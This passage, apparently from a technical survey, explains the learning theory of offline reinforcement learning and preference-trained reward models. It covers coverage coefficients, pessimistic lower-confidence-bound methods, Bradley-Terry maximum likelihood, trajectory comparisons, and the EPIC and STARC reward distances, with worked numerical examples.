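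A large set of intermediate states hides where each initial action leads. The algorithm must either detect the difference Δ, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or collect about √S samples so that some intermediate states repeat. Until then, its regret is about 1/2. In simpler problems, failing to detect a difference of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to regret, but here it can lead the algorithm into a state where it can't identify a good action. This doesn't contradict Golowich and Moitra's result, which requires closure for every linear function, not just a short list of functions.

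Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values accurately and choosing a safe policy are separate difficulties. Several added conditions make the choice manageable, such as a clear margin between the best action and the alternatives, or a KL penalty in the objective for departing from a reference policy. With the penalty, and given completeness, the number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the regret under the penalized objective.

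### What carries over to reward models

Most of these difficulties come from learning long-run values. Fitting a reward model to direct judgments involves no Bellman updates, so it doesn't require completeness. Suppose that the task has one step, that r and r̂ are both linear in d features of length at most 1, and that the data cover all feature directions equally, as Wang and colleagues assume. The error on any single response is then at most √d times the root-mean-square error, and therefore

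Regret ≤ 2 · √d · (root-mean-square error).

With 100 features and a root-mean-square error of 0.001, regret is at most 0.02, however hard the optimizer searches.

If coverage is uneven, √d becomes 1/√λ, where λ measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction. In the running two-action example, with one feature per action, λ is 0.001, the probability of b. The root-mean-square error is √0.001, so the bound on the error at b is 1, which equals the actual error. In a one-step task, a low average error allows high regret only if the data cover some direction poorly or the true reward lies outside the class.

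With H steps, known transitions and the same conditions at each step, this bound grows only by a factor of H. Wang and colleagues' construction does not apply here, because its long-run values are linear in the features but its rewards are not. Before the last step, every ordinary state has zero reward, so a linear reward would also have to be zero in the special state. In one of their two cases, however, the special state has a nonzero reward at every step.

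The constructions with hidden transitions also don't apply to a language model that writes a single response for r̂ to score. Each token is added to the text, so the next state is known and deterministic. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that with deterministic transitions, realizability and all-policy coverage are enough to learn even long-run values. Hidden transitions can matter if the outcome depends on something the policy doesn't control, such as a user's next message or the movement of a physical object.

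Some systems also estimate long-run value by scoring an unfinished response by the reward it is likely to earn once complete. If developers train such a scorer on its own estimates for longer versions of the text, errors can in principle multiply from token to token, because Wang and colleagues' bound holds even when transitions are deterministic.

Chen and Jiang's tree applies directly to language models, since its only unknown is the reward. Each action is a token and each leaf is a complete response, so the tree amounts to a one-step choice among |A|^H responses. Unless good responses have something in common that r̂ can learn, judgments of some responses give almost no information about the rest. These bounds all concern what an algorithm can learn from data. A separate lower bound from 2025 covers the case where the algorithm receives a fixed, imperfect reward model.

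## From 2020: pessimism and guarantees that need coverage of one good policy

The lower bounds do not rule out doing nearly as well as a policy that the data cover, even if the data contain little information about other policies. In 2020 and 2021, theorists proved that a method called pessimism achieves this. It lowers each estimate by as much as the estimate could plausibly be wrong, and then maximizes the lowered estimates.

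### Why the action with the best average can stay wrong

Rashidinejad and colleagues motivate the correction with the bandit described earlier, in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 990 samples of the best action and one sample of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of those ten samples has a reward of 1. In that case, maximizing estimated reward without the correction selects a worse action and has a regret of 1/4, so the expected regret is about 0.24. Another million samples of the best action would not help, because its estimated reward is already exact.

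The data are nearly ideal by the usual measure, the coverage coefficient of the best policy, written C* in this literature. With one state, C* is one divided by the best action's share of the data, so here C* is 1.01.

With a fixed list of actions, more data of the same kind would eventually include many samples of each one, and the problem would disappear. The proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues keeps the regret constant as the number of samples N grows by using a different bandit for each N, with N³ actions. The best action gets 91% of the draws. With 500 samples, that leaves about 45 draws for 125 million inferior actions, so almost no inferior action is drawn twice. Each inferior action gives a slightly higher reward than the best action half the time and zero otherwise, so at least one of the 45 almost certainly looks better. Preference data for language models are similar in that most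 responses appear only once, although real responses share features that a reward model can learn from.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only two actions, whose average rewards are 1 and 0. Every observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain N − 1 samples of the good action and one of the bad. That one sample exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, so the regret never falls below about 0.16, however large N is.

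### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

The remedy takes account of how many samples each average rests on. Let N(a) be the number of times action a appears in the data, |A| the number of actions, and δ the probability of failure that the user will accept. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is

Γ(a) = √(ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a))),

or 1 if the action never appears. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every action's true reward is within Γ(a) of its estimate. The algorithm picks the action with the highest value of r̂(a) − Γ(a), called the lower confidence bound.

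In the example with eleven actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.055 for the best action and 1.74 for each of the others. The best action's lower bound is about 0.44. An inferior action that paid 1 on its only draw has a lower bound of −0.74. An inferior action with ten draws would have a higher lower bound than the best action only if all ten paid 1, which has about one chance in a million.

The same rule prevents regret in the running two-action example. Suppose b is missing from 1,000 judged samples and r̂ wrongly extrapolates a reward of 1 for it. The penalty of 1 reduces b's score to 0, while a keeps a score of about 0.85. The algorithm therefore picks a and has no regret, even though r̂ is as wrong about b as before.

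Algorithms that collect their own data often add a similar term instead of subtracting it. This makes them try uncertain actions, and the new samples correct any overestimate. With a fixed dataset there are no new samples, so an overestimate that causes a policy to be ranked first remains uncorrected.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used a cutoff instead of a graded penalty. Its method estimates how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and treats every pair below a threshold as worth 0, the lowest possible value. Some earlier methods checked only how often the action was taken in that state. A treatment that doctors chose both times they saw a rare condition would pass that check, even with only two observations. In one small test problem, earlier methods got worse as the dataset grew, because larger datasets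 included rare events whose estimated values these methods relied on. Their performance recovered only with far more data.

### Why the optimized policy's coverage drops out

Let a* be the best action and â the one the algorithm picks. As long as every estimate is within its penalty of the truth,

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + Γ(a*)
= [r̂(a*) − Γ(a*)] + 2Γ(a*)
≤ [r̂(â) − Γ(â)] + 2Γ(a*)
≤ r(â) + 2Γ(a*).

The second inequality holds because â has the highest lower bound, and the last because a lower bound cannot exceed the true reward. Regret is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), which doesn't depend on how well the data cover â.

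The regret bound for plain maximization has two terms, the overestimate of π̂ and the underestimate of π*. Maximizing r̂ − Γ removes the first, because r̂ − Γ is never above the true reward, but it increases the second to as much as twice the average penalty of π*. This tradeoff is worthwhile because π*, unlike π̂, does not depend on the data.

The coverage coefficient determines the size of what remains. The best action appears about N/C* times, and very probably at least half that often, so

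Regret ≤ 2 · √(C* · ln(2|A|/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that N is at least 8C* · ln(1/δ). For the 1,000 samples above, the bound is 0.16. With 125 million inferior actions instead of ten, it would only rise to 0.30, because the number of actions appears inside a logarithm. The algorithm also does not need to know C*.

### How fast regret falls

Apart from logarithmic factors, this rule's regret is of order √(C*/N). Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order when C* is at least 2. Their proof uses two similar problems. In both, one action is worth 1/2. The other action, which makes up a share 1/C* of the data, is worth slightly more than 1/2 in one problem and slightly less in the other. Detecting a difference of Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples of the second action, and the data contain only N/C* of them, so differences smaller than about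 √(C*/N) can't be detected reliably.

When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and the much simpler rule of picking the most frequent action works better. This rule fails only if the best action happens to appear in half the samples or fewer. With C* = 1.5, the chance of this is at most 0.3% for 100 samples and about 10^−26 for 1,000. The lower-confidence-bound rule can't match this exponential improvement without giving up its guarantee for larger C*. A bigger penalty makes it behave more like the most-frequent rule, but also makes it neglect good actions that are uncommon in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of δ gives the best rate for both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6. Optimism, by contrast, achieves the best possible regret in bandits when the algorithm collects its own data.

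This weakness disappears once there are at least two states, as in a contextual bandit. For S states, the regret of the pessimistic rule is of order

√(S · (C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

again up to logarithms, and for every C* no algorithm can do better. If the data come entirely from an expert, C* is 1 and only S/N remains, which is the rate of behavior cloning. This term comes from states in which the data never show the best action. With 100 states and a million samples, the formula gives 0.0001 for expert data, 0.0011 if C* is 1.01, and 0.010 if C* is 2. Four times as much data would cut the regret by a factor of four in the expert case but only by about two when C* is 2. A small departure from expert data is therefore enough to change the rate from 1/N to 1/√N.

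The factor C* − 1 arises because coverage limits the states in which other actions can appear in the data as often as the best one. Such states make up at most a share of order C* − 1 of the total. In all other states, the best action has a much smaller penalty than the others, so the algorithm almost always picks it, even if the rewards are close.

Copying the most frequent action in each state does not work here. In some problems with C* = 1.1, the regret of this rule stays at 0.1 or more even with unlimited data, because the most frequent action can be wrong in a tenth of the states.

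### Tasks with many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to tasks with H steps. They split regret into the same parts. They call the overestimate of π̂ the "spurious correlation", because the policy and the errors depend on the same data. If someone had chosen π̂ without looking at the data, unbiased errors would average to zero. They call the part that concerns π* the "intrinsic uncertainty".

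Their algorithm works backward from the last step:

1. Estimate the long-run value of each state-action pair at this step, using the values already found for the next step.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a), and keep the result within the possible range of values.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when moving back a step.

The penalty has to satisfy one condition. With high probability, it must be at least as large as the estimation error in the first stage for every state-action pair and every step h at once. Given this,

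Regret ≤ 2 · Σ_h (average of Γ_h over the pairs that π* visits at step h).

The bound requires no assumption about coverage, because poor coverage of π* results in a large penalty. Jin and colleagues also don't require the data to come from a single policy. Whoever collects the data may choose actions in any way, even adversarially, as long as the rewards and next states come from the real environment.

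A usable penalty exists when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, which also makes every Bellman update linear. If φ is the feature vector of a pair, then

Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where β is a scaling factor of order dH, up to logarithms, and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data, plus the identity matrix. The expression under the root is roughly one divided by the effective number of samples in the direction of φ. In the earlier citation example, the root for an answer with 10 citations is about 5/√n after n samples, with the same factor of 5 as before.

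If K trajectories cover the best policy's behaviour, regret is of order d^1.5 · H²/√K, up to logarithms. With ten features and 20 steps, bringing this below 1 out of a possible 20 takes about 160 million trajectories. Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the uncertainty along π*'s path. Their upper and lower bounds differ by the factor β, so it may be possible to improve how regret depends on the number of features and steps.

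For tasks with a finite list of S states and no shared features, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the best possible rate. They assume that the rewards are known and only the transitions need learning; Chen and colleagues say that unknown rewards make the analysis only moderately harder. The number of samples required for a regret of ε is of order

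S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²),

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can succeed with fewer than this order.

Rashidinejad and colleagues needed a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10,000 times larger than Li and colleagues' factor when γ is 0.99. Part of the improvement comes from reusing the whole dataset in every round of the calculation instead of splitting it. The rest comes from a tighter penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues set theirs as if the next state's value could vary over its whole range, from 0 to 100 in this case, which gives a penalty of about 1, before constants and logarithms, for a state-action pair with 10,000 samples. Li and colleagues use the variance observed in the data. If the next state's value has a standard deviation of 5, their penalty for the same number of samples is of order 0.05.

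This rate describes how the required number of samples grows, but it is a poor guide to how much data to collect. With 100 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives 200 million samples. With the explicit constants in the proofs, which Li and colleagues call conservative, success is provably impossible only below about 8,000 samples and guaranteed only above 600 trillion, even before including the logarithmic factor.

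The formula does not contain the number of actions. An algorithm that samples every state-action pair equally from a simulator needs S · |A| in place of S · C*. Chen and colleagues point out that good offline data can therefore require fewer samples, because the data concentrate on the pairs that matter. They leave open whether methods that never build a transition model, and so use less memory, can be optimal at every level of accuracy.

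### What the guarantee requires

The penalty has to be large enough for every action the optimizer might choose, because a single penalty that is too small can cause a large loss. In the two-action example, a penalty of 0.05 on b would leave b with a score of 0.95, so the algorithm would pick it and lose 0.9. Making every penalty ten times larger guards against this, but it also makes the regret bound ten times larger and pushes the algorithm toward the actions most common in the data.

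A penalty based on sample counts accounts only for random noise. If the true reward lies outside the class of functions being fitted, part of the error remains however much data there is, while the penalty keeps shrinking. In the citation example, if readers dislike every citation after the fifth, a linear reward model will overrate answers with many citations, and with enough data the penalty of order 5/√n will no longer cover the error. For neural reward models, it is also not obvious how to count samples for a response absent from the training data. Pessimistic methods for preference data face the same problem. Penalties for moving away from the reference policy avoid it by using that distance as a rough substitute for uncertainty.

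Pessimism also can't find what the data don't contain. If no doctor in a dataset ever prescribed the best drug, the algorithm will at most find the best of the drugs they did prescribe. Its guarantee applies to every comparison policy π, however, so

Regret ≤ the smallest value, over all π, of [J(π*) − J(π) + 2 · (average penalty over π)].

Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 and has an average penalty of 0.3. Comparing the learned policy with it gives a regret bound of 0.6. If another policy earns 0.8 and has an average penalty of 0.02, comparing with that policy instead lowers the bound to 0.14. For a language model, it is likewise more useful to compare with a broad policy than with the single best response.

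## From 2023: an accurate preference-trained reward model with a bad best policy

The pessimistic methods described so far learn from recorded rewards, but reward models for language usually learn from comparisons, which record only which of two responses a person preferred. In 2023, theorists proved that a reward model can fit such data accurately while the policy that maximizes it remains bad, no matter how many comparisons are collected. They also showed how to adapt pessimism to this kind of data.

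### From comparisons to rewards

The standard model of these choices, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by assuming that the difference in scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one. The unit of reward therefore depends on how consistently people choose, and if labellers were twice as noisy, the fitted gaps would be half as large.

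Developers fit r̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. For example, if people prefer the first of two responses 73% of the time, the fitted reward difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

Preference comparisons determine only differences in reward between responses. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the preference probabilities, so no amount of comparison data can determine that constant. This is harmless when a policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. It is more serious when no comparisons connect two groups of responses. If people compare formal answers only with formal ones, and casual answers only with casual ones, the data do not determine which group is better, unless the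 two groups share features that r̂ can learn from.

### Accuracy on the pairs people compared

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a one-step problem in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). For a language model, the features could be the activations in its last hidden layer, and fitting the reward would then mean learning only the weights θ.

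Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over all n comparisons. The maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ c · κ · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

where c is a constant and κ depends on the range of rewards. The norm on the left weights errors by the data's own covariance:

‖θ̂ − θ‖²_Σ = (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) = average of ((θ̂ − θ) · z)² over the comparisons.

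Written out this way, it is the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps on the pairs that people compared. The result therefore guarantees low reward error on the training distribution, and quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the root-mean-square error. It does not bound the error in the weight of a feature that never differs between the two responses, because that error adds nothing to the norm.

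The factor κ is one divided by the slope of the choice curve at the largest possible gap g, so κ = 2 + e^g + e^(−g). It is about 10 for a gap of 2 and 150 for a gap of 5. Once one response is much better, nearly everyone picks it, so further choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

### Four responses and one unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four responses. Two features determine the rewards, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. A third feature, zero for all four responses, is included only so that the weights sum to zero, as their set-up requires. Of the n comparisons in the data, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 4 has the highest true reward but is not in any of the comparisons.

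Only the single comparison gives information about the first weight. Response 3 is better than response 2 by 1, but the labeller prefers response 2 with probability 27%. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the length of θ allows. The table gives the result for n = 10,000, assuming the second weight is estimated correctly.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after the unlucky choice | Coverage term |
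|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 100 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The policy that maximizes r̂ picks response 1 and has a regret of 1. Since this happens about 27% of the time, the expected regret is about 0.27 for large n. Zhu and colleagues state that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers n above 500, and a direct calculation gives at least 0.26 for smaller n.

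Meanwhile, the reward model looks more accurate as comparisons are added. In the unlucky case, the root-mean-square error of its reward gaps on the compared pairs falls from about 0.03 with 10,000 comparisons to about 0.003 with a million.

The example depends on the second pair's share of the data shrinking as n grows. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons were between responses 2 and 3, the chance that most of those 100 choices favoured response 2 would be below one in 100,000. If the share stayed at 1%, more data would solve the problem, as in the earlier bandits with a fixed list of actions.

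### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy uses the same data and fitted weights but chooses the policy by a different rule. Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of policy π's responses.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set of all weights within a distance f of θ̂ in the data-weighted norm, with f large enough that the set very probably contains the true weights.
3. Score each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set give to θ · (φ̄(π) − v), where v is a fixed reference vector.
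4. Return the policy with the highest score.

The lowest value in step 3 has a simple form:

θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − f · √((φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄(π) − v)).

The square root is the coverage term, which is large when the policy's average features differ from v in directions that few comparisons cover. Subtracting it gives the same kind of lower confidence bound as in the earlier methods, but for a policy's average features instead of each action separately. If Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal.

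The table's last column gives the coverage term with v set to the features of response 3. Suppose f is 0.04, which is usually enough to include the true weights after the unlucky choice. The scores of responses 1 and 2 then fall to about −2.5 and −2.6, response 3 stays at 0, and response 4 scores 0.06, so the rule picks response 4, which is the best response. Response 4 is well covered even though it never appears in the data. It differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, and people compared responses 1 and 2 9,999 times.

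A more cautious f of 0.3 would give response 4 a score of −0.2, and the rule would pick response 3, for a regret of 0.1. In general, as long as the set contains the true weights,

Regret ≤ 2f · (coverage term of π*).

The regret bound goes to zero because f shrinks with 1/√n and the coverage term of response 4 stays near 1. Simulations of this problem used 10 to 500 comparisons, with 100 repetitions at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the data-weighted error of maximum likelihood fell but its policy did not improve, while the pessimistic policy's regret went toward zero.

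The method needs a reference vector, v, because comparisons only determine differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so the first weight stays unknown however often they are compared, and the lower bound on either response's reward can be arbitrarily low. With v set to (1, 0), the method measures each response's reward relative to the second response's, and the coverage term is at most 1. They recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. The choice of v does not affect plain maximization, but it changes the penalties and so can change which policy the pessimistic rule picks.

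No other method can do much better in general. Let Λ be an upper limit on the coverage term of the best policy (a number here, not the matrix of the previous section). Zhu and colleagues prove that with more than six features, Λ at least 2 and enough data, every algorithm has a regret of at least order

Λ · √(d/n)

on some problem. Their construction gives each prompt one response that people rarely compare with anything, and this response is slightly better or slightly worse than a well-covered alternative. The pessimistic method's bound has the same order when the range of rewards is fixed. With 3,000 features, Λ = 2 and 100,000 comparisons, the formula gives about 0.35 before constants, so the guarantee is weak at the scale of a real reward model unless a few features do most of the work.

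Having labellers rank several responses at once doesn't remove the need for pessimism either. InstructGPT's labellers did this, and its developers split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the pairs works, and that fitting the whole ranking is more precise given enough data. But the four-response example applies to both methods, because a pair is itself a ranking of two responses.

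### When the reward or the choice model is wrong

The theory assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, but in InstructGPT, training also changed the features. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound whose term for the reward's curvature does not shrink with more data. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove this term. For neural networks, they suggest approximating the pessimistic rule, for example with the penalties mentioned earlier for leaving the reference policy.

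The choice model can also be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind Bradley-Terry that it says real preferences often violate: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in rewards matters, and choices are independent across pairs. Statisticians have proved that maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards when choices follow the model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) instead starts from an arbitrary distribution of comparisons and examines when a Bradley-Terry reward can represent it.

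A wrong choice model matters most for pairs that nobody compared. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain only the first two pairs, the fitted model matches them perfectly but predicts that people will prefer A to C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. The ranking an optimizer acts on therefore depends on which pairs the developers collected. Pessimism doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for random noise.

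### Comparing whole trajectories

In tasks with many steps, people often compare two complete trajectories, as Christiano and colleagues' labellers did with short clips. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues extend the pessimistic approach to these comparisons and to general classes of reward functions in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. If that reference is one of the two distributions that produced the data, the new policy is very probably at least as good as the behaviour that generated that distribution. The search over policies and reward functions is computationally hard in general, so they suggest a practical approximation.

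The guarantee again requires the data to cover only one policy, but coverage is now measured over whole trajectories. If each of H actions is C times as likely under a policy as in the data, a trajectory can be C^H times as likely. For C = 2 and H = 20, that is about a million.

Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each step separately isn't enough in general. Suppose an agent chooses x or y at each of two steps. Half the trajectories in the data are x then y, and half are y then x, so both actions are common at both steps. In one problem, x has a reward of 1 and y has a reward of 0 at each step. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Every trajectory in the data has a total reward of 1 in both problems, so either trajectory in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. The best policy chooses x twice in the first problem and y twice in the second, for a total reward of 2.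 No algorithm can tell from the data which problem it faces, so every algorithm has a regret of at least 1 in one of them. If the data included the reward at each step, a single trajectory would be enough to identify the problem.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from these lower bounds that learning from preferences is strictly harder than standard offline reinforcement learning, where coverage of each step can be enough. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the conclusion depends on how the data arise. They assume that both trajectories in each pair come from the same policy, and that this policy chooses actions using only the current state. Such a policy could not produce the data in the two-step example without also producing x twice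 and y twice. With a pessimistic algorithm, they obtain a regret of order

H² · √(C/n),

where C is the largest-ratio coverage coefficient of the best policy at any single step. The bound omits logarithms and constants that depend on the choice model. It also requires a form of Bellman completeness for every candidate reward function.

Learning from trajectory labels can still take more data than learning from per-step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that when each trajectory has one noisy score for its total reward, the number of trajectories needed can grow with H⁴, compared with a known lower bound of order H³ when every step has its own reward. Their hard case has one state per step and no randomness in the transitions, so the extra factor comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one label. Labels that record only whether every step succeeded can require far more trajectories. With 30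 steps, reducing the regret below 1/8 can take over 250 million, even with a coverage coefficient of at most 2, because almost all trajectories fail without showing which step was wrong.

Comparing single actions avoids some of these problems. Zhan and colleagues assume that people judge each action by the long-run reward that would follow from it under the best policy. The relevant reward range is then the reward lost by taking one wrong action, which can be much smaller than the range of a whole trajectory's reward, and this keeps κ down. Their algorithm picks the action with the highest fitted value, without pessimism. However, it requires that near-ties between actions be rare and that the data include enough comparisons involving every action in the states that the best policy visits.

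### Scoring responses or comparing them

Developers who have a numerical score for each response can fit either the scores themselves (a pointwise loss) or the differences between scores for the same prompt (a pairwise loss). *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a low pointwise error also limits the error in predicted preferences. The curve that converts score differences into preference probabilities has a slope of at most 1/4, so if each score is within 0.1 of the truth, the difference is within 0.2 and the predicted probability is within 0.05. A low preference error doesn't limit the pointwise error, because shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount leaves the preferences unchanged.

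Lee and colleagues compare pointwise and pairwise losses, both using squared error, to see which leads to better policies. In their model, a score is the sum of a part that the reward model can learn and an offset that depends only on the prompt. Suppose that graders score mathematics answers 3 points lower than other answers, and that r̂ can detect formulas but not the topic. A pointwise fit may then learn to penalize formulas. A pairwise fit cancels the offset, because both responses answer the same question. They construct a problem in which the choice between the two losses determines whether the best policy is found.

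Pairwise fitting has a disadvantage because it learns only from variation within each prompt. If the reference policy gives one kind of response 99% of the time, only about 2% of pairs contain both kinds. A pointwise fit can also compare scores across prompts, which helps when there is no offset. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the pointwise fit always had lower regret when there was no offset, but the pairwise fit overtook it as the offset grew.

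Lee and colleagues also tested both losses on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 1,000 prompts, using three public reward models to supply the true scores. Each fitted model was linear in 3,072 features and chose responses for 200 new prompts. The pairwise fit had lower regret under all three reward models when each training prompt had at least 64 scored responses, and its regret was 10% to 24% lower with 512. These experiments used numerical scores, and they leave the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model to future work.

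The choice of loss changes the size of the error, but coverage still determines how much regret that error can cause. Lee and colleagues' earlier bound for plain maximization holds for either loss. Their pessimistic rule subtracts ε · √(C(π) − 1) from each policy's modelled reward, where ε is an upper limit on the same root-mean-square error as in that bound. This gives

Regret ≤ 2 · √(C* − 1) · ε,

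where C* is the coverage coefficient of the best policy.

In the running two-action example, ε is about 0.032 and this bound is 0.002, compared with about 2 for plain maximization. The penalty lowers b's score from 1 to about 0.001 and a's from 0.9 to 0.899, so the rule picks a and has no regret. But the limit on the error has to be valid. If the developer had assumed an ε of 0.003, b's score would have fallen only to about 0.9, and the rule would have picked b.

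## From 2024: whether reward-model accuracy predicts the resulting policy

A pessimistic rule like the one by Lee and colleagues requires a valid bound on the reward error. Developers usually have an accuracy score instead, which is the share of response pairs in a benchmark that the reward model ranks correctly. From 2024, several groups tested how well this score predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Theorists had already proposed measures that ignore differences between r̂ and r that can't affect the choice of policy.

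### Distances between reward functions

If r̂ is twice r, the average gap between them may be large, but the same policy is best under both. Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. For example, a robot might gain a bonus for each step towards its goal and lose it for each step away. Over a long run, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state.

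Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance mentioned earlier, which ignores both scale and shaping. It first replaces each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any shaping cancels out of this expression. If ρ is the correlation between C(r̂) and C(r) over a chosen distribution of transitions, then

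EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that

Regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖r‖₂ · (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ).

Here ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is large enough that no transition, at any step, is more than K times as likely under π* or π̂ as under the chosen distribution. K is therefore a largest-ratio coverage coefficient, as in the basic regret bound.

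In the running two-action example, the EPIC distance is 1 because r and r̂ rank the two actions in opposite orders. Adding a common third action can make the distance much smaller. Suppose actions a, b and a new action c make up 50%, 0.1% and 49.9% of the data, with true rewards of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. If r̂ is exact except that it gives b a reward of 1, the EPIC distance over these data is only 0.04, but maximizing r̂ still selects b, which gives 0.9 less true reward than a.

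Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this type to test their method, EPIC. Their "Mirage" reward for a maze equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random actions and 0.00005 on data from an expert. A reward model fitted by regression was further away, at 0.036 and 0.034. But a policy trained on the regression model had a return of −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. On a mixture of random and expert data, which reached the misleading spot, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

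Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, removed the dependence on how often the data contain each transition. One version of their distance has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with the average over next states of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′), where V is the long-run value under R of a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
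3. Measure the distance between the two results.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the final distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. On this scale, the three-action example has a distance of 0.59, no matter how rare b is in the data.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if r̂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (J_max − J_min) · d(r, r̂),

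where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest true values of any policy, d is the STARC distance, and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies always attains. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

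Neither distance is easy to compute for a real reward model, because both require the true reward and need r̂ to be meaningful on transitions that the data may not contain. EPIC averages over transitions between randomly paired states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 such transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). The 2025 paper proposes a distance that tolerates more missing transitions.

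STARC also requires an estimate of V, and sampling noise inflates the measured distance. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared two rewards that differed only by shaping. The true distance was 0, but their estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still ranked several rewards in the right order. For a language model, an unweighted distance would have to cover every possible response.

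### How well accuracy scores predict policies

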